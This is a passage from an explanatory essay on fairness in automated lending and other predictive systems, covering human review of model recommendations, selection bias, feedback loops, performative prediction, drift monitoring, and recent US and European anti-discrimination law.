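Other explanations list the features that contributed most to a score. Cavus and Yardimci cite audits of SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for producing such lists, in which the explanations were less faithful to the model and less stable for disadvantaged groups. An applicant who gets an unfaithful explanation may spend a year trying to improve something that had little effect on the score.

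### Do human reviewers correct the model?

When a refused applicant asks for a human review, the reviewer will usually see the model's recommendation. Several recent experiments suggest that people give such recommendations too much weight.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people to choose between job candidates with the help of AI recommendations, some of which were racially biased. Without AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With a moderately biased AI, they preferred whichever group it favoured. When the bias was severe, they followed the AI's recommendations about 90% of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Under some conditions, the AI swayed even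 people who thought its advice was poor.

Professionals did no better in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025). Human resources and banking staff from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow an AI that wasn't programmed to be fair as one that was, according to the EU Policy Lab's summary (2025). The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but didn't eliminate it.

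Some reviewers avoid learning the reasons for a model's rating. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000. They could see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, and the explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to look, most often when their bonus depended on repayment.

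In all three experiments, people made an initial decision. A reviewer who hears an appeal has a specific complaint to check, and might be more sceptical. A bank could make that more likely by having someone with no stake in repayment judge the file before seeing the score. It would also need to write rules for when reviewers may depart from the model, and enforce them. Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception. But the Massachusetts investigation alleged that until 2018, underwriters could override the models at their own discretion. They had no written policy on how to make exceptions, and some applicants with similar finances got different results.

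### Who appeals?

Even a perfect reviewer helps only the people who appeal. In the running example, the lender wrongly refuses 120 people in group A and 80 in group B, and its true positive rate is 80% in both. Suppose 30% of those in group A appeal but only 10% of those in group B, perhaps because they have less time or expect less from the lender. If all these appeals succeed, the lender approves 36 more people in A and 8 more in B. This corrects 44 mistakes, but it also creates a gap between the groups, because the true positive rate rises to 86% in A and only 82% in B.

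A high success rate among appellants would not show this, because it leaves out everyone who gave up. CK and OQ were both unusually persistent. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, lost there in June 2020, and got an answer from the Court of Justice in Luxembourg in December 2023. Few people would pursue a refused loan for five years, and even fewer would do so for a phone contract.

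### What no single appeal can show

Some of Earnest's models used the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Massachusetts alleged that this feature penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A refused graduate whose notice correctly gave her college's default rate as the reason could confirm the figure and learn which colleges would have got her a loan. She still couldn't tell whether the feature affected one racial group more than another. State investigators could look for that pattern because they had access to the company's practices. They alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

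A person may need other people's records to check the explanation she was given. In CK's case, a court-appointed expert concluded that she could verify the agency's account only with a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The other people scored have privacy rights too. The Court of Justice of the European Union also directs that such material go to a court or authority, which may be better placed than CK to compare the scores.

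Operators can make patterns easier to find by keeping the right records. Under its settlement, Earnest must store the data behind each application, the model's prediction, how staff used that prediction, the decision and, if Earnest made the loan, whether the borrower fell behind. A record of appeals would also help. The debt collector in the earlier example failed to record a third of group B's repayments. If 20 refused applicants each send in bank statements proving that they repaid an earlier loan, a lender that treats the appeals separately will correct 20 files. If it compares them, it will notice that the same collector handled all 20 debts, and it can correct the records of people who never appealed.

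## Do fairness corrections last once a system is in use?

Engineers fit a lending system's fairness correction to past records. Once the system is running, its decisions determine which outcomes the lender sees next and can change how borrowers fare. Applicants also change for reasons unrelated to the lender. Any of these can undo the correction without the lender noticing.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

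The lender in the running example sees outcomes only for the people it approves, not for the 440 it refuses in group A or the 620 in group B. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Courts have it too, since they cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released.

Without any assumptions about the people it refused, the lender can work out only this much:

| | Group A | Group B |
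|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 56% | 38% |
| Precision | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| True positive rate | 52% to 100% | 34% to 100% |
| False positive rate | 15% to 100% | 9% to 100% |

The true positive rate is lowest if everyone the lender refused would have repaid (480/920, or 52%, in group A), and 100% if none of them would have. The real rate is 80% in both groups, but the lender can't confirm that, and it wouldn't notice if one group's rate fell to 65%. The lender can check demographic parity and equal precision exactly, but that is a bad reason to prefer them.

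The usual way to narrow these ranges is to assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same recorded features. The assumption fails if loan officers acted on something they didn't record, such as an evasive answer in an interview.

Some comparisons don't need the assumption, as Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. Suppose a lender is considering a rule that would have refused 100 past applicants with a certain profile. Its loan officers lent to 70 of them, and 60 repaid. The rule looks best if the other 30 would all have defaulted. Even then, refusing all 100 would be wrong 60 times and approving them all would be wrong only 40 times, so approving them is more accurate whatever the 30 would have done. But if the officers had lent to only 40 people and 35 had repaid, refusing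 all 100 could be wrong anywhere from 35 to 95 times, and the lender couldn't tell which choice was more accurate.

Liu, Molinari and Velez apply this reasoning to a whole rule. They fill in each missing outcome with whatever makes the rule's decision correct, then look for a rule that still does better. If one exists, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and does not widen the gap in approval rates, whatever the missing outcomes are.

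The method counts all mistakes as equally bad, though a default costs this lender four times what a repaid loan earns. It also needs examples of both repayments and defaults among people of every recorded type, but a lender that has enforced a strict cut-off for years has no outcomes for people below it.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Missing outcomes do more damage when an operator retrains its model on the outcomes it has. The standard example is predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model it as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent recorded crimes in one district, and black balls those in another. Every day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime,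 the police add another ball of that colour.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. The police therefore never learn that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, every patrol eventually goes to the district with the 11% rate.

Ensign and colleagues tried the model on two districts of Oakland, California, which had 609 and 379 incidents on record. They estimated that the districts had 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 56.7% of their time in the busier district. Patrols allocated by the old records would spend 61.6% of their time there. Over 100 days, that means an officer would spend about 62 days in the busier district and find 227 incidents, compared with 38 days and 108 incidents in the other. The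 busier district would account for 68% of the new records because it has more crime and also more police looking for it. As its share of the records rises, it gets more patrols, which makes the next batch of records more lopsided.

The remedy is to discount incidents that police found because they patrolled a district so often. If officers spend 90% of their days in one district, the department throws away 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. The number of new records from each district is then proportional to its crime rate. The table shows the average result if the police update their patrols every 100 days.

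| Share of patrols in the busier district | All incidents kept | With the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| After 100 days | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| After 200 days | 64.4% | 60.5% |
| After 300 days | 65.4% | 60.1% |
| In the long run | 100% | 56.7% |

Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, by running its prediction method on the Oakland data for a year at a time. Its patrol rates varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right level. With the discount, the rates hovered around that level but were still noisy. A police department could apply the discount without access to the software's code, since it changes only the input records. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the drift but doesn't stop it.

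These results assume that officers find crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rates. If officers are quicker to make arrests in one district, the discount will reproduce that bias.

A lender can correct its training records in a similar way by giving more weight to borrowers who were unlikely to be approved. A borrower who had a one in four chance of getting a loan would count as four people. But weighting can't make up for people who had no chance of getting a loan, because there are no records of them to weight.

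### Loans that help a group or hurt it

A correction that approves more of group B will at least show the lender how those people repay. It will also change their finances. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask what happens to a group's average credit score after one round of lending. Suppose a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. For someone whose chance of repaying is p, the expected change is

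75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

A loan helps the borrower on average if p, the chance of repayment, is above 67%. The lender in the running example breaks even at 80%, so it refuses some people whom a loan would help on average. Lowering the cut-off to 67% would help the group, but each loan to someone below that level does harm on average.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance and 500 have a 40% chance. The lender approves the safest first.

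| Loans made | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 300 (the most profitable number) | +15.8 |
| 500 | +17.3 |
| 700 | +5.3 |
| 800 | −0.8 |

If the lender approves 80% of a much larger group, demographic parity will push it towards making 800 loans to the smaller group, because cutting back on loans to the larger group would cost it more. The smaller group would then end up worse off than if it had received no loans.

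Liu, Dean and colleagues compared Black and white borrowers by running the same calculation on the 301,536 credit scores from 2003 that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity did not and had nearly the same effect as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times as much, no criterion lowered the group's average, because such a cautious bank lends to few people who are likely to default.

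The scores are real, but Liu, Dean and colleagues assumed the changes of 75 and 150 points and didn't follow any borrowers. Their experiment shows that parity can harm the group it is meant to help, but not how often it does. They also find that harm is less likely if the bank has been underestimating the group's ability to repay.

Instead of equalizing a rate, a lender could choose the loans that raise the group's average score most, up to a limit on lost profit. In the table, that means 500 loans. The extra 200 would cost the lender an average of $500 each, or $100,000. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) builds limits of this kind into training to find the most accurate model that meets them. Both approaches depend on a good estimate of how loans affect people, which few lenders have.

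The lender may get some of the money back. Lending to someone just below the cut-off costs it little today, and a borrower who repays may return as a safer customer. In simulations with the same credit scores, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to between 550 and 620, depending on how much a repayment raised a score, and left the cut-off for white applicants almost unchanged. When the same people applied again, the lender's losses were smaller than if it had ignored fairness. But when the method narrowed the gap partly by refusing more white applicants, the lender did best by ignoring fairness, which is another argument against levelling down.

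Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against judging a system by its accuracy. In one simulation, credit scores fell by 150 points after a default and could never rise. Lending to more Black applicants made them less likely to repay future loans, yet the model became more accurate. Many of the new borrowers defaulted and their scores fell so far that refusing them was then correct.

### Predictions that change the outcome

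In both policing and lending, acting on a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction in their paper *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

An example adapted from theirs shows what retraining does. Half of a bank's applicants have steady jobs and half don't. If everyone got the same loan terms, 70% of those with steady jobs and 30% of the others would repay. But the bank offers cheaper loans to people it expects to repay, which affects whether they do. Each percentage point that its prediction is above 50% raises an applicant's true chance of repaying by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.2 points.

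1. The bank trains its first model on borrowers who all got the same terms, and predicts 70% and 30%.
2. It sets interest rates accordingly, and 74% and 26% repay.
3. It retrains and predicts 74% and 26%. Now 74.8% and 25.2% repay.
4. After a few more rounds, the predictions settle at 75% and 25%, and exactly those shares repay.

Perdomo and colleagues call the final model performatively stable because retraining no longer changes it. It is also perfectly calibrated, but the bank's predictions have widened the gap in repayment from 40 points to 50. If fewer people in group B have steady jobs, the model has also widened the difference in base rates between the groups, and an audit of its calibration would not detect the change.

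The stable model also does not have the smallest average squared error. The model that does would predict repayment rates of 83% and 17%, while the actual rates would be 77% and 23%. Its predictions are slightly off, but they push repayment rates so far apart that people's behaviour becomes easier to predict. A bank that cared only about long-run accuracy would therefore have a reason to make its riskier customers worse off.

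A model that is repeatedly retrained doesn't always stop changing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if small changes to the model have only small effects on people and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, the model can keep changing forever. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that suitably adjusted retraining can converge even when the model's influence is strong, as long as something independent of the model also affects the outcome. Convergence would make retraining more predictable, but a stable model can still be unfair.

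### When the applicants change

A correction can also fail because conditions change after it is made. The lender's lottery raised group B's false positive rate from 10% to 20% to match group A's. Suppose that people in A who look safe on paper but tend to default stop applying, and the model's false positive rate in A falls to 10%. If the lender keeps the lottery, the rate in B will stay at 20%, and the correction will cause the kind of gap it was supposed to remove. A bias can even reverse once a model is in use, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model.

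The best evidence on how fairness changes over time comes from medicine. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used the records of 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them on every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The fairness gaps between Black and white patients and between women and men changed over the decade. Nobody had used these models to treat patients, so the models' predictions can't explain the changes.

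Davis and colleagues also tested versions that they updated whenever calibration for the whole population got worse. The readmission model needed six updates and the mortality model two. When fairness had drifted, updating sometimes restored it and sometimes widened the gaps. Even when the gaps had been stable, an update could widen or narrow them. This is to be expected, since the updates were designed to improve only the overall figures. A lender should therefore compare the groups again before putting any retrained model into use.

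Drift can be sudden. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model in clinical use that issued 43% more alerts in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, because the patients and their symptoms had changed. The model had to be switched off for a time. A widening gap between groups is harder to notice than a jump in alerts, and will go unseen unless somebody measures it.

### What monitoring needs and what it costs

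To measure a gap, the lender must know each applicant's group. It has to ask for this sensitive information and protect it, and some applicants will decline to give it. Small groups also produce uncertain figures, even in large datasets. In the 2013 test data, Davis and colleagues' mortality model caught an estimated 8.6 percentage points more of the deaths among women than among men. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 22.5 points in men's favour to 21.5 in women's. Women made up less than 8% of the patients, and very few of them died. Pooling several years of data would make the estimate more precise, but the lender would then take longer to notice a change.

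The lender also needs outcomes for people it would normally refuse. The most reliable way to get them is to approve a random sample of these people. If it approved a tenth of them, it would make 44 extra loans in group A and 62 in group B. About 20 of these borrowers would repay and 86 would default. The lender would lose $324,000 overall on these loans, more than the $240,000 it expects to earn from all 2,000 applicants. Even then, it could only estimate that group A's true positive rate was between about 73% and 89%.

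A bigger lender could afford this more easily, because precision depends mainly on sample size. With 200,000 applicants and the same profit on each, those 106 loans would cost just over 1% of its profit. A small lender could sample mostly from people just below the cut-off, who default less often, but it would then know little about everyone else. Successful appeals also reveal wrong refusals, though the people who appeal are not a random sample.

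The sample would harm borrowers too. Based on figures from Liu, Dean and colleagues, 86 people would each lose 150 points from their credit scores so that the lender could check its model. The lender could reduce the harm by making these loans smaller or forgiving the ones that go bad. A court would have a harder time justifying such a sample, because it would have to release randomly chosen people it considers dangerous.

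Finally, someone has to decide in advance how large a gap would make the lender stop using the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) lists this among the unsolved problems for hospitals, along with how to test whether fairness has changed. A sensitive alarm will often go off by chance. A lender that runs a check every quarter for ten years, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect two false alarms for each gap it watches. It could wait for two bad quarters in a row before acting, but a real problem would then last at least three months longer.

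The rule also has to specify what replaces the model. If the lender hands decisions back to its loan officers, it should know how large the gap was when they were in charge.

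## What does discrimination law require of a predictive system, and what does it forbid?

In 1978, four federal agencies issued a guideline for job tests that is the closest American law comes to defining an unacceptable gap between groups. The agencies would generally treat a test as suspect if one racial, ethnic or sex group passed at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. The lender in the running example falls short of four-fifths, with a ratio of 0.68. After the lottery, it approves 44% of group B and 56% of group A. That raises the ratio to 0.79, still eight loans short.

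A ratio below four-fifths does not prove that anyone broke the law. The agencies wrote the guideline to decide which employers to investigate, and lenders later began using it. It also ignores the number of applicants. If the lender had only 50 applicants in each group and approved 28 and 19 of them, the ratio would again be 0.68, but a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. Courts therefore consider statistical significance too. The lender could also reach four-fifths by refusing 85 more people in group A, which would not help anyone in group B.

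### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Disparate impact entered American law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company, a utility in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. In that state 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees without diplomas were already doing the work well, and the Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful whether or not the company meant to exclude anybody. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. A case has three steps:

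1. The people suing show that a particular practice, such as a cut-off or a feature in a model, has a disproportionately bad effect on their group.
2. The employer or lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The people suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need.

From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included a rule for lenders known as the effects test. Under this test, a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, quotes the test in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

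In the running example, an applicant from group B could easily satisfy the first step by pointing to the ratio of 0.68. The lender could answer that creditworthy people in both groups have an 80% chance of getting a loan, and that approved borrowers repay at nearly the same rate. If a court accepted that the model predicts repayment and that repayment differs between the groups, the lender would satisfy the second step. So the law starts from something like demographic parity but doesn't require it.

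At the third step, the applicant might find a model that is just as accurate and approves more applicants from group B. She could not offer the lottery as her alternative, because it would eliminate the lender's expected profit.

### When the correction is the discrimination

Another legal problem with the lottery is disparate treatment. About eleven people lose loans through it because they belong to group B, even though the lender was trying to make its error rates equal.

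The leading case on this conflict is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. Black candidates passed at less than 60% of the white rate, and none scored high enough for an immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The Court held that an employer may discard results on racial grounds only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The low pass rates weren't enough, because they satisfied only the first of the three steps. But the Court added that an employer may consider how to give every racial group a fair opportunity while it is still designing a test.

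*Students for Fair Admissions* (2023) made corrections based on race even riskier. The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because places are limited, so favouring some applicants disadvantages others. The ruling concerns public bodies and institutions that take federal money, and most lenders can make an extra loan without denying one to somebody else. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately forbids lenders to discriminate by race, and a lender that uses race to decide who gets a loan should expect a sceptical judge.

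These cases concern exams and university places, so they apply only indirectly to lending models. They suggest that choosing among models is the safest correction. As long as none of the models uses group membership, every applicant faces the same rule, and nobody loses a result they have already received. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a neutral admissions policy that a Virginia high school had adopted partly to diversify its intake, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

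Adjusting the training is legally riskier. The finished model can ignore group membership here too, but engineers used that information during training to shift approvals from one group to another. If the model does this by giving higher scores for a stand-in for group membership, such as part-time work, a refused applicant could argue that the lender used the stand-in to hide a preference it may not apply openly.

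Using separate cut-offs for different groups carries the most legal risk. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employment-test cut-offs that differ by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Hellman argues that the law permits some uses of race inside an algorithm, for example to judge which evidence is relevant to whom. But a lender would find it much harder to defend requiring a 60% chance of repayment from one racial group and 40% from another.

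Credit law had an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which let a lender extend credit to a disadvantaged class of people who would probably not get it under the lender's usual standards. Lenders could define that class by race or sex until 2026, when the CFPB barred them from defining it by race, colour, national origin or sex, according to the rule summary in the agency's *12 CFR Part 1002*. NCLC notes that the new restrictions apply to for-profit lenders.

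A lender that finds a gap takes less legal risk by changing its model for future applicants than by rescoring people it has already approved, because those people would be in the same position as the New Haven firefighters.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that this liability treats differences in outcomes as a sign of unlawful discrimination even if nobody intended any, and so pushes organisations to rebalance their results by race, which violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment.

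That account leaves out the second and third steps, in which a lender wins if it has a good reason for its practice and there is no better alternative. But the worry about incentives is justified, because a company that wants to avoid being sued at all has to avoid the first step, and the simplest way to do that is to adjust its decisions until its numbers show no disparity between groups. The Supreme Court warned of this danger in 2015, in the same case in which it upheld disparate-impact claims in housing.

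According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, the order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and pushed them to drop pending ones and ask courts to lift settlements already won. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August 2026, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. An executive order can't repeal a statute, though, so it doesn't stop private people from suing.

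The CFPB went further and changed the credit regulation, Regulation B. It proposed the change in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. It published the final rule, largely as proposed, on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under the Act.

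The CFPB's argument rests on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB concluded that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). Housing law, by contrast, forbids making a home "unavailable" because of race, a word that describes a result. Supporters of the change told the agency that it would reduce unnecessary burdens on lenders.

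NCLC replies that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it strengthened the Act in the 1970s. Committee reports from both houses said that the effects test was intended to apply to credit, and Congress later amended the Act several times without restricting the test. This is good evidence of what legislators wanted, but the current Supreme Court usually gives more weight to a statute's text than to committee reports. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, so neither the CFPB's new position nor its old one carries special authority.

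For predictive systems, the critics' practical objection is more serious than the historical one. Bloomberg Law's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) explains that lenders will now face claims only where there is evidence of intentional bias, such as emails. A model does not produce that kind of evidence. The student lender Earnest allegedly used a college's default rate in a way that penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, which could happen without anyone intending it.

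The rule may also discourage corrections. Its official commentary still counts a neutral criterion as discrimination if the criterion works as a stand-in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". An engineer who raises the weight on part-time work so that more women get loans arguably intends to advantage them. A cautious lender could conclude that it is safest not to measure its gaps, because a lender is unlikely to have intended gaps it never measured.

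Two lawsuits challenge the rule, which applies to lenders unless a court sets it aside. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs, including BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. BLDS and SolasAI test models for bias, so they have business at stake. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the Court may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit on 29 October.

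### Where disparate impact survives

What an applicant can do now depends on what she applied for.

| Decision | Can she bring a federal disparate-impact claim? |
|---|---|
| Mortgage or home-equity loan | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Car loan, credit card or personal loan | Only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading of the Act |
| Job or promotion | Yes, under the Civil Rights Act |

The housing claim rests on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. In January 2026, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC points out that repeal would not remove a right the Court found in the statute. The employment claim rests on the 1991 law, and job applicants are suing the software company Workday under federal employment law.

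State law fills part of the gap for other loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and Maryland amended its fair housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects. This protection is uncertain because the executive order also directs the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides these state laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

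The hypothetical lender might therefore have to defend the same model under different rules in different places. It still needs to know its approval ratio and whether a less discriminatory model exists if it makes mortgages or lends in New York. But if it makes only car loans in a state without such a law, it currently has no reason under disparate-impact rules to find out.

### Colorado's two laws

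Colorado tried to require more with SB24-205, the first comprehensive American law on AI, which it passed in May 2024. Companies that built or used AI systems for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as any use of an AI system that led to unlawful differential treatment or impact. Companies also had to assess their systems' effects, run a risk-management programme and report discrimination to the state attorney general. A violation could cost $20,000.

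Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations, and the legislature later postponed its start to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the law covered its chatbot Grok because recruiters and mortgage brokers use it, and that Colorado was violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing xAI to change what Grok says. xAI also called the law vague and objected that it applied to companies with no offices in the state. The free-speech argument suits a chatbot better than a credit model, whose output is a number used to decide whether somebody gets a loan.

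The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April, and its argument also applies to credit models. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* sets out the argument's two parts. First, the department argued that the state compels discrimination, because a company that must prevent unequal results will have to distort its model by treating people differently according to race and sex. Second, it argued that the state authorises discrimination, because the law exempted systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department argued that both violate the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause.

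The first part has some mathematical support, since Wilms and Heitz proved that the most accurate way to shrink a gap often amounts to using separate cut-offs for each group. But SB24-205 required reasonable care, not equal results, and it covered only impacts that were already unlawful. A lender could have shown care by checking its records for missing repayments, dropping a feature that added little accuracy, or asking borderline applicants for rent receipts, none of which treats anyone differently by race. The second part depends on what "expand" means. Advertising to more people expands the pool of applicants without favouring anyone who applies, but approving more people from one group to expand the pool of customers would favour that group.

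If the first part succeeded, it would threaten other disparate-impact statutes as well as Colorado's, because every such statute gives companies some reason to consider results by group. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted in the New Haven case that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection.

No court has had to decide that in Colorado. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* compare the two laws in detail.

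| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk programme | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons after a refusal | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Yes | Yes, if commercially reasonable |

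The legislature thus kept most of what a refused applicant needs to hold a lender to account but dropped the duty to look for unfairness between groups. The new law strengthens accountability in one respect, by removing exemptions for banks and credit unions. A human reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and may not simply defer to the system. The experiments described earlier suggest that the last requirement will be the hardest to meet.

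Even so, the applicant can correct only facts about herself, not a score or prediction. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, and the new law divides liability under them between the company that built a system and the company that used it, according to fault. It also voids contracts that shift that liability. Goodwin expects this to push companies to do the testing that the legislature no longer requires. Large firms with much to lose may do so, but a small lender that has never faced a discrimination suit might reasonably risk skipping it.

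It is also uncertain who will enforce the new rights in January. Applicants can't sue under the law; only the attorney general can enforce it. On 27 April, the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) barred the attorney general from acting, under either the old law or its replacement, on any violation up to 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The court gave xAI 28 days to make that request, but its wording leaves unclear whether the period starts with the final adoption of rules or of a replacement law. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the new law, which made the deadline 11 June. But according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), the attorney general didn't propose rules until August and scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October, and enforcement was still suspended in early October.

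### Europe's test of justification

European law has a similar pair of prohibitions. Direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment, can almost never be justified, even if the prediction behind it is accurate. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of sound statistics. A European lender that used separate cut-offs for men and women would face the same objection.

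Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, can be justified only if the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. EU law applies this test to loans for race and sex, but it covers age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in employment. National laws may go further.

A Bulgarian case from 2015 shows how demanding the test can be. An electricity company had installed meters six or seven metres above the ground, too high to read, in a mostly Roma district, and below two metres elsewhere. The company said it did this because of tampering. The Court of Justice told the Bulgarian judges to ask whether the company could have prevented tampering in some other way and, if not, whether the burden on residents was still out of proportion to the benefit. The three American steps don't include the second question. An American lender with a real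 business need and no equally good alternative wins its case, whereas a European one could still lose if its model did too much harm relative to its benefit.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that software can't carry out such a test. European judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what counts as a disadvantage, how large it must be and what evidence proves it, and they have never fixed a threshold like four-fifths. In a British case about a rule that protected employees only after two years in a job, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified. The Court of Justice thought this gap did not look large enough to show discrimination, but added that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for years.

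Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell do want engineers to supply evidence. They propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people approved. In the running example, group B makes up 58% of refusals and 40% of approvals. The analyst then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way. Suppose the lender's decisions divide up by income like this:

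| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 455 of 650 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Lower income | 105 of 350 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Total | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |

Within each income band the disparity disappears, as it did within departments at Berkeley. Whether that clears the lender depends on whether income is a fair basis for comparison. It may be if income predicts repayment and the lender has no better evidence, but a judge might disagree if members of group B earn less because employers discriminate against them. Software can calculate the disparity both overall and within income bands, but it can't determine which comparison matters. Much American law also requires judgments that can't be calculated, since a ratio of 0.68 doesn't show whether a business need is legitimate.

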